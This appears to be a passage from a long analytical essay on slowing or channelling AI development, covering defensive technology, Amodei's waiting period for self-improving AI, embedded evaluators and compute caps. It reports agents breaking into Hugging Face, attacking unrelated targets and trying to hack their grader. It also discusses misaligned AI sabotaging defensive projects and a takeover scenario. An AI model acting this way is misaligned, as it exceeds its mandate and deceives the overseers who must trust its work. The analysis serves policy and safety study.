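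The wide use of agents is a harder objection to answer. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. Aguirre warned in 2025 that a capability becomes extremely difficult to withdraw once it has spread, which now counts against his plan. A government could adapt the plan by leaving existing agents on the market and requiring approval only for more capable ones. OpenAI could then keep selling GPT-6 Astra, but it would be strictly liable for any harm the model did and would need permission before training a stronger successor.

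## Developing defences before dangerous capabilities

Aguirre and Bengio both want to change what kind of AI people build. In another form of directed development, people try to make the world harder to attack before anyone has AI that is good at attacking it. Bostrom called the general idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002).

Bostrom thought that nobody could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because some people would evade any ban. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since stopping most of them prevents most of the damage, but not for a weapon that copies itself, because one breach could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and therefore which comes first. Bostrom wanted them to delay biological weapons for as long as possible while promoting vaccines, antiviral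 drugs, protective gear and sensors.

Suppose, for illustration, that terrorists will be able to engineer a pandemic in 24 months and that defences against it will be ready in 36. If the chance of an attack is 1% in each of the 12 months between, the total chance is about 11%. Finishing the defences six months sooner, or delaying the terrorists' capability by six months, cuts this to about 6%. Delaying both by six months leaves it at about 11%. A slowdown in AI can therefore reduce this risk only if work on the defences continues at close to its usual speed.

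People who accept this principle can still disagree about which technologies to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, because it could help people manage the dangers of other technologies.

### Which technologies to advance

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. They would delay technologies that increase risk and advance three kinds that reduce it. Their co-author Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of each, and AI has rough equivalents:

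| Kind | What it does | Sandberg's example | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at a power station | Alignment methods |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm from outside | Seat belts and airbags | Software patches, vaccines |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | Narrow tools in place of agents |

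Moving compute from capability work to safety research would therefore count as differential development too.

The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Prediction can fail badly. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as with research that makes a virus spread more easily. It is much harder for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. AI is a general-purpose technology, but a particular defence against it, such as a better air filter, usually is not.

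Solar power is good evidence that people can change the timing of a technology's development. Its backers paid for it before it was competitive, and the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90%. An early version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters for AI models that people have already downloaded.

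### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin set out his version in late 2023 in an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates the idea as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The words "decentralized and democratic" add a condition that Bostrom did not have, that the defences should not give more power to a central authority. Buterin adds it because he thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, and he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

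Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. People update their pocket air testers to detect it, and buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Together with the filters, this reduces spread to fewer than one new case per infection on average, and the outbreak disappears within two months.

AI safety researchers replied that this would be fine if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that it might be only six. In that case, they said, people must also slow the dangerous technologies down. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of the first essay and proposed two policies in response.

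The first is legal liability for the harm AI does. He would place it on users, who decide what an AI system does, and also on the companies that build or host it, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack, which would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security. It would also punish some victims for takeovers that nobody could have prevented, so a court would need some standard of reasonable care.

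The second policy is a "soft pause", to be used if AI systems begin doing things that risk catastrophe. It would cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so that no government could quietly exempt its own army. The pause would not affect laptops and other consumer devices.

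Buterin calls both policies stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. They are meant to gain time for building defences. However, the soft pause fits poorly with the rest of his philosophy. Since the chips need signatures from all three bodies, any one body could switch off most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Chip makers and governments would also have to agree to the scheme, and one of the main attractions of building defences is that nobody has to wait for an agreement.

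### Resilience instead of restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, support some of the same policies without expecting superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to restructure around them. They want governments to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such restrictions are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and create single points of failure, where a flaw in one model would affect everyone who had to rely on it.

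Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defences close to where the harm would occur instead of inside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing. An email provider can check where the message comes from and where its links lead, so it is better placed to block phishing.

This argument is convincing however fast AI improves, but the belief that there will be enough time to develop defences depends on that speed. Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI within a year and a half, though an AI company is the easiest place to adopt AI, so hospitals may well be slower. Slow adoption is not entirely reassuring, because a hospital that takes five years to adopt a new system may also take five years to adopt a new defence, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

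### Giving defenders a head start

Cybersecurity provided a real test of developing defences first in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. One flaw the model found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

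The defenders gained time, though probably only months. Anthropic said at the announcement that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. An AI system can find a flaw in hours, but someone has to confirm it, write a repair and test it, and every user has to install the result. Organisations outside the programme benefited only from the patches that reached them. Meanwhile, other developers were catching up. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, so at least one rival soon had models capable of a serious intrusion.

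Anthropic could choose who used its model because it kept the weights private. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its weights, so for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October it instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement.

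This is probably because hacking mostly requires ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing the data was still worthwhile if it did little harm to the model's other abilities, since the model failed twice as often on the test. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on the missing material, much as Harvey trained an earlier Kimi model on legal work. Removing the data also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems.

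If so much research serves attack and defence alike, it might seem pointless to speed any of it up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a reason to disagree. In its model, large organisations use the newest science for defence, and small groups that might attack them are *T* years behind. Science advances at a rate *g* a year, and AI lets the small groups gain a fraction *x* of the capabilities they lack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability is then

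(*s*/*o*) ÷ [(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*]

where *s* and *o* measure how readily science produces defensive and offensive technology. If *s* and *o* are equal and the small groups are ten years behind, the ratio is:

| Scientific progress | *x* = 0 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 7% a year | 1.97 | 1.33 | 1 |

Faster science helps defenders because it makes a ten-year lead over attackers worth more. That advantage disappears if AI gives everyone the newest capabilities at once, which is a good argument for releases like that of Mythos Preview. But the model only covers attackers who are behind, so it is no reason to worry less about a leading company losing control of its own AI.

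### What one country or funder can do alone

Defence avoids much of the problem that makes pauses difficult. In the two-developer game described earlier, a company that slows down alone helps its rival, but fixing its own software makes a company safer whatever its rival does and may also win it customers.

Sandberg adds that if 20 laboratories could each build something dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 88%. By the same arithmetic, a useful defence that any of 20 funders could pay for has an 88% chance of being funded, even if each funder has only a 10% chance of seeing its value. However, many defences benefit people who did not pay for them, so each funder may wait for another to pay. Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund such projects.

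Only the part of Bostrom's idea that involves speeding up protective technologies works this way. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, warns that the full version, which also delays dangerous technologies, may need more coordination than countries can achieve.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should not race China to superintelligence, because it might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. Like Carlsmith, they think better algorithms will probably defeat limits on AI in the long run. They suggest that it "may be more feasible to channel its development" towards forms that favour defenders. But they discuss this only briefly and say nobody yet knows whether or how it can be done, so the paper is weak evidence that channelling AI would work better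 than restricting it.

Rendall and colleagues make a better case for sharing safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods that prevent this, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As Gan's model of racing companies suggests, some of the benefit might be lost because safer developers would go faster, but most of it would remain.

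Their paper also mentions the fear that AI might help a country build an impenetrable missile shield. Its rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack, so the rival might strike before the shield was finished. This should worry supporters of defensive technology, because it means a plainly defensive system could start a war. Vaccines and secure software are much safer choices because they protect one country without leaving another exposed.

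### Defences that take years to install

AI will speed up some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where most of the work is digital. Defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Defence would fall further behind if models that could help build biological weapons arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse.

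Barnett and Scher add that defences would have to work in every relevant field, since an attacker needs only one that is poorly defended. If there were five such fields, each with an independent 90% chance of adequate defences, the chance that all five were covered would be 59%. This is a serious objection to relying on defence alone, but it is a poor reason not to build defences, because protecting four of the five fields would still prevent many attacks. Barnett and Scher also accept that the approach may avoid some risks in practice.

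People may also fail to build defences that they know they need. Chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI system to talk people out of them before such cases appeared. He also pointed out that even after Covid, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, but Anthropic started it only once it had a model that could do the damage the project was meant to prevent.

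### Defences that a misaligned system might design

The argument is hardest to make when the attacker is the most capable AI in the world. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, misaligned AI systems win the trust of the US government and then kill everyone with a biological weapon. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument but thought humanity had a better chance. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

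Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that a well-aligned rival AI could prepare countermeasures in time. But there might be no such rival. If the best systems were all misaligned, people would be asking them to design the defences, and the systems could do poor work on projects that threatened them while doing excellent work on the rest.

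Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested a way to catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. If the AI had missed an excellent idea that the experts found, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on what such an omission meant. He compared them to the public, which does not conclude that OpenAI is malicious whenever the company neglects a sensible reform.

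Davidson's check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it works only for projects that human experts can think of and judge for themselves. That is a strong reason to build such defences now, while people can still check the designs. An air filter installed in 2026 will work the same way whatever goals an AI system has in 2028. But it will not help against a system that people have already trusted with their government or army. For that case, Kokotajlo thinks there is no substitute for making sure the most powerful AI is aligned.

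## Anthropic's waiting period for AI that improves AI

Aligning the most powerful AI takes time, and by mid-2026 many of the people building it doubted they would have enough. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for US help in developing tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. They wanted "the option to buy time", which they said the world lacked the means to use, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said the effort would work only if it was international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

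### From an open letter to a proposed law

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he thought every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

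His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

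Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The technology writer Michael Parekh lists Demis Hassabis among those who also agreed that day, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter, in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown too, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" but signed the White House Accord two weeks later.

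The executives who agreed had committed to little. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has costs. A company could meet that standard by spending slightly more on monitoring.

Amodei became more specific on 30 November, when his second essay proposed five principles for a US law covering companies at or near the frontier:

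1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A new and significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help to improve later ones.
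5. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic's June proposal relied mainly on restricting release, so the power to block internal use fills a large gap. The fourth principle is the newest and the only one that slows a developer whose models pass every test.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Whether that is worth doing depends partly on Amodei's claim about speed. Some of the evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity restates loss as roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

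In November, OpenAI released loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5 in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to those figures. By their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%.

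This probably exaggerates how much AI progress has sped up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Catching up would bend the graph in the same way even if AI had done none of the research. The earlier slope is also misleadingly flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training.

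METR's study of Anthropic is more useful because it measured overall capabilities. METR's main estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration.

If so, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out as follows:

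- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If the extra speed comes only from methods, those must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
- Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

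Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. But Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that the company probably bought more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Counting that compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. This matters for Amodei's proposal because a rule that holds back new models doesn't limit how much compute a company can add.

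A doubling doesn't prove that runaway progress will follow, either. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. Amodei is right that AI research has become much faster, and a government would be unwise to wait until people agree on why.

### Evaluators inside the companies

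Customers can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers were using it the month before, so a rule about internal use needs someone inside the company to check it. Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

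David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the comparison fails. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators voluntarily. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before both collapsed.

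METR's work at Anthropic gives Karpf some support. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, which is more than a captured auditor could do, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

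Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators compulsory, which answers half of Karpf's objection. Pay and the power to redact remain problems. A company may have good reason to hide its methods from competitors, but that doesn't justify hiding them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

### How the waiting period works

Under the proposed law, the waiting period would operate like this:

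1. A company finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, it may not use the model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The model could not design training methods or write code for capability experiments, for example.
3. Capability researchers carry on with older models. Anthropic's own version lets safety and security staff use the new one straight away.
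4. A qualified agency can make the wait substantially longer.
5. When the wait ends, the model joins the research.

California's SB 27, a December 2026 bill with a similar rule, would also let a company sell the new model during the wait, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company therefore need not lose any sales because of such a waiting period.

The rule slows RSI by keeping researchers' tools slightly out of date. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

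(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose, for illustration, that better models double a company's research labour every *D* days. If a rule keeps its models *L* days behind, the company has 2^(−*L*/*D*) times the labour it would otherwise have, and its research runs at 2^(−0.55*L*/*D*) times the speed. The loss of speed is then:

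| Labour doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| 6 months | 3% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 months | 8% | 31% | 43% |
| 1 month | 16% | 53% | 68% |

So a waiting period has little effect while models improve slowly and much more once they improve fast. Amodei's name for it, "a control rod", is fairly apt, since control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. A fixed rule that has the most effect when progress is most dangerous is also easier to write than one that officials must keep adjusting. However, the figures in the lower rows would not last, because slower research also means labour takes longer to double.

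Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough. Amodei said no incident prompted this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites pressure on AI companies from competition and investors as the reason Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days.

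### How much time it would gain

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated the effects with its model of AI progress. Dewi Gould and J. Bostock ran the same model separately for superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The estimated delays are:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
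|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The two sets of results agree well, but they come from one model, so an error in it could affect both. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on generous assumptions. The longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. A company could get round Amodei's rule by making many small improvements. The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that Anthropic continues its experiment until AI has automated the work in question.

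The six-week delay in pretraining achieves even less by this measure, only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can probably use better methods than the one planned for November.

In September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining one year would require a 174-day wait. The true figure may be higher, because returns seem to diminish as the wait gets longer (a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day). The agency in Amodei's proposal could choose a wait that long, but the 60 to 90 days he proposed starting with would gain only about four to six months.

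The waiting period has benefits besides delay. According to Parekh, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security, and is moving over 100 more. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Gan's models, described earlier, suggest that moving resources into safety can matter more than the length of a pause. Six weeks spent improving security might prevent the theft of a model, even if the wait barely delays the next model.

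### Too small, or the wrong thing first

Olle Häggström finds the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of models, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, he calculates, the policy would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that, largely because researchers would keep making progress during each wait with a model that was only slightly worse.

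Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. Lifland thinks the delay is worthwhile and likes the chance to practise. Practice is useful because nobody has tried such a rule before, and legislators would want to know whether staff followed it and how much it slowed research. Anthropic would help by publishing the answers.

Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Amodei does not think Anthropic is on such a course, so this principle will not persuade him. A better way to judge his condition is by how far waiting alone would set Anthropic back. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a 60-day wait delayed Anthropic by about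 two months, adopting it alone could use up much or all of its lead. That is a fair reason to want a law first, but it does not justify choosing 14 days over 30, which Amodei has not explained.

Lifland would begin with a pause in AI research and fall back on slower development only if China refused a deal. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland expects alignment to take longer than the American lead over China will last, so he considers an international agreement almost unavoidable. If he is right, even a 90-day wait solves very little, though it would give negotiators a few more months, and the evaluators who verified the wait could later verify a pause.

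Amodei replies that a pause would let authoritarian states build AI first and would postpone great benefits. The first point is weak against Lifland's plan, under which development would resume if China insisted on racing. The second is stronger, but how strong depends on how much harm each year of delay does, and estimates of that from the models discussed earlier differ widely.

### What counts as improving AI

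A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would first have to define it. Amodei says RSI covers a broad spectrum of activities. At one end, Anthropic has for years used AI to speed up calculations on its chips and to write code that filters training data, and nobody found this alarming. At the other end is full RSI, which people might not be able to follow. There is no natural point between the two at which automation becomes dangerous.

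A waiting period avoids part of this problem. Whether a model may help with the research depends only on its age, which is much easier to check than how much of the work humans are doing.

The rule still needs a way to tell capability research from safety research. If a new model finds a fault in the training software, fixing the fault may make the next model both safer and more capable. A tool for understanding what goes on inside a model may help align it and show how to train it faster. Companies would be tempted to call such work safety research. One solution is to let safety teams use the new model but keep their results from capability teams until the wait ends. That would slow some safety work, since the people training the next model need to know what safety teams have found.

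Legislators must also decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Pachocki has suggested that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure and set common limits, which no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve scientific problems and write code. A rule based on loss alone would have counted GPT-5.2 as hardly better than GPT-4. Companies also prepare and divide up their training text differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

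A safer rule would compare each model with the same company's earlier models and count it as new if it had a clearly lower loss *or* did clearly better on a set of research tasks. To stop companies from avoiding the wait by advancing in small steps, the rule could use the best model whose wait had ended as the baseline, rather than the model just before it.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf's main complaint in September was that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks the proposals all help Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He would rather have existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, act more aggressively against AI companies.

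Some of this is out of date, because in November Amodei went beyond self-regulation and asked for a law under which officials could stop Anthropic from training or using a model. Amodei also said, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued. But until such a law passes, everything Anthropic does about pacing is voluntary and can be abandoned, as its promise to pause was. Amodei also chose the 60 to 90 days himself, and Congress might well treat his figure as the most it could reasonably demand.

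Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want to take the decision away from companies and national governments. They see the race as an assurance game, like the one described earlier, and argue that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. They think evaluators who are engaged by a company and judge it by its own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity.

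An assembly suits part of this job. How much risk people should bear in return for faster cures is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. The length of a waiting period is also simple enough for ordinary citizens to decide after hearing experts. But they would still need evaluators to inspect a company's computers, and they would have no power to enforce their decision. Washington and Beijing would have to agree in advance to accept it, and governments that trusted each other enough for that might be able to agree on a waiting period themselves. An assembly might be more useful to a single government that wanted public backing for a strict rule.

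### Does a slowdown favour the leader?

It is reasonable to suspect that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's position, because Karpf was right that the company was ahead when he wrote. Its proposals differ in whether they would protect that position. Compulsory audits and evaluators would probably help Anthropic a little, since it has already let evaluators in and rivals that haven't would need to catch up. If all progress slowed, each model would also stay competitive for longer, giving every frontier company more time to earn back what it had spent.

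A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because it has the best new model and cannot use it for research. The wait also makes it harder for the leader to use better tools to pull further ahead. Shared limits on loss would be even worse for the leader, which would reach each limit first and might have to pause while others caught up.

Anthropic's own conduct fits this. If going slower were good for business whatever rivals did, Anthropic could have adopted the 60 to 90 days. Its shares did rise by about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the 14 days to cost much. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how investors would react to a longer wait.

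Amodei's argument that a company has most influence at the frontier rests on his "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices attracts staff and customers, and its rivals then copy it. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, which is a bad trade-off if its safety standards are too low. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. OpenAI matched his promise on evaluators within hours, which suggests that good practices can spread quickly between companies of similar strength. Anthropic could probably wait longer, lose some of its lead and still keep most of its influence.

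## Caps on the computing power used for AI research

A waiting period makes a company's researchers work with older models, but the company can still buy more chips and run more experiments. The AI Futures Project also wants to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that only a small number of companies have enough compute to matter, so inspectors would have few to check.

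### Four options for the US government

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed four rules in August that the government could impose on American companies:

1. **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce this by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
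2. **Minimum shares of compute**, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for openly published safety research. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. **A bar on using recent models for AI research.** Researchers might be allowed only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep it below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

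The pause is a stopgap that the government would replace with either the second rule or the third as it got better at enforcement. Lifland and colleagues were confident that a severe slowdown would be good once AI reached roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their software engineers than stop using it. They disagreed about whether to impose one immediately, but all wanted to start with milder trials.

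Auditors struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so under the second rule they would mostly check that the company had published its results and code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and then give the benefit to its rivals. However, researchers might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a 5% minimum and raise it once the publication rules worked.

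Lifland and colleagues admit that the 1% ceiling is enormously high. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion per flight-hour. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

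### Disclosure first, then reallocation

In November, two members of the group worked out the compute rule in more detail. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would begin with disclosure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit.
3. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company counts idle chips separately.
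4. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

The second stage moves compute away from capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an example company, whose rounded figures do not quite add up to 100%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
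| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under a cap, the company's chips stay in use, and most of them now earn money. That makes a cap much cheaper than switching the chips off, and customers get more use out of existing AI. However, the company could spend its extra income on more chips, and 19% of a larger total would allow more research.

Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. They also count training on customers' conversations. They accept that there will be many edge cases and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. Their argument for disclosure is stronger than their argument for any particular cap. If a company did not disclose all its chips, it could obey almost any slowdown rule on some of them and break it on the rest.

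### What a 15% cap would gain

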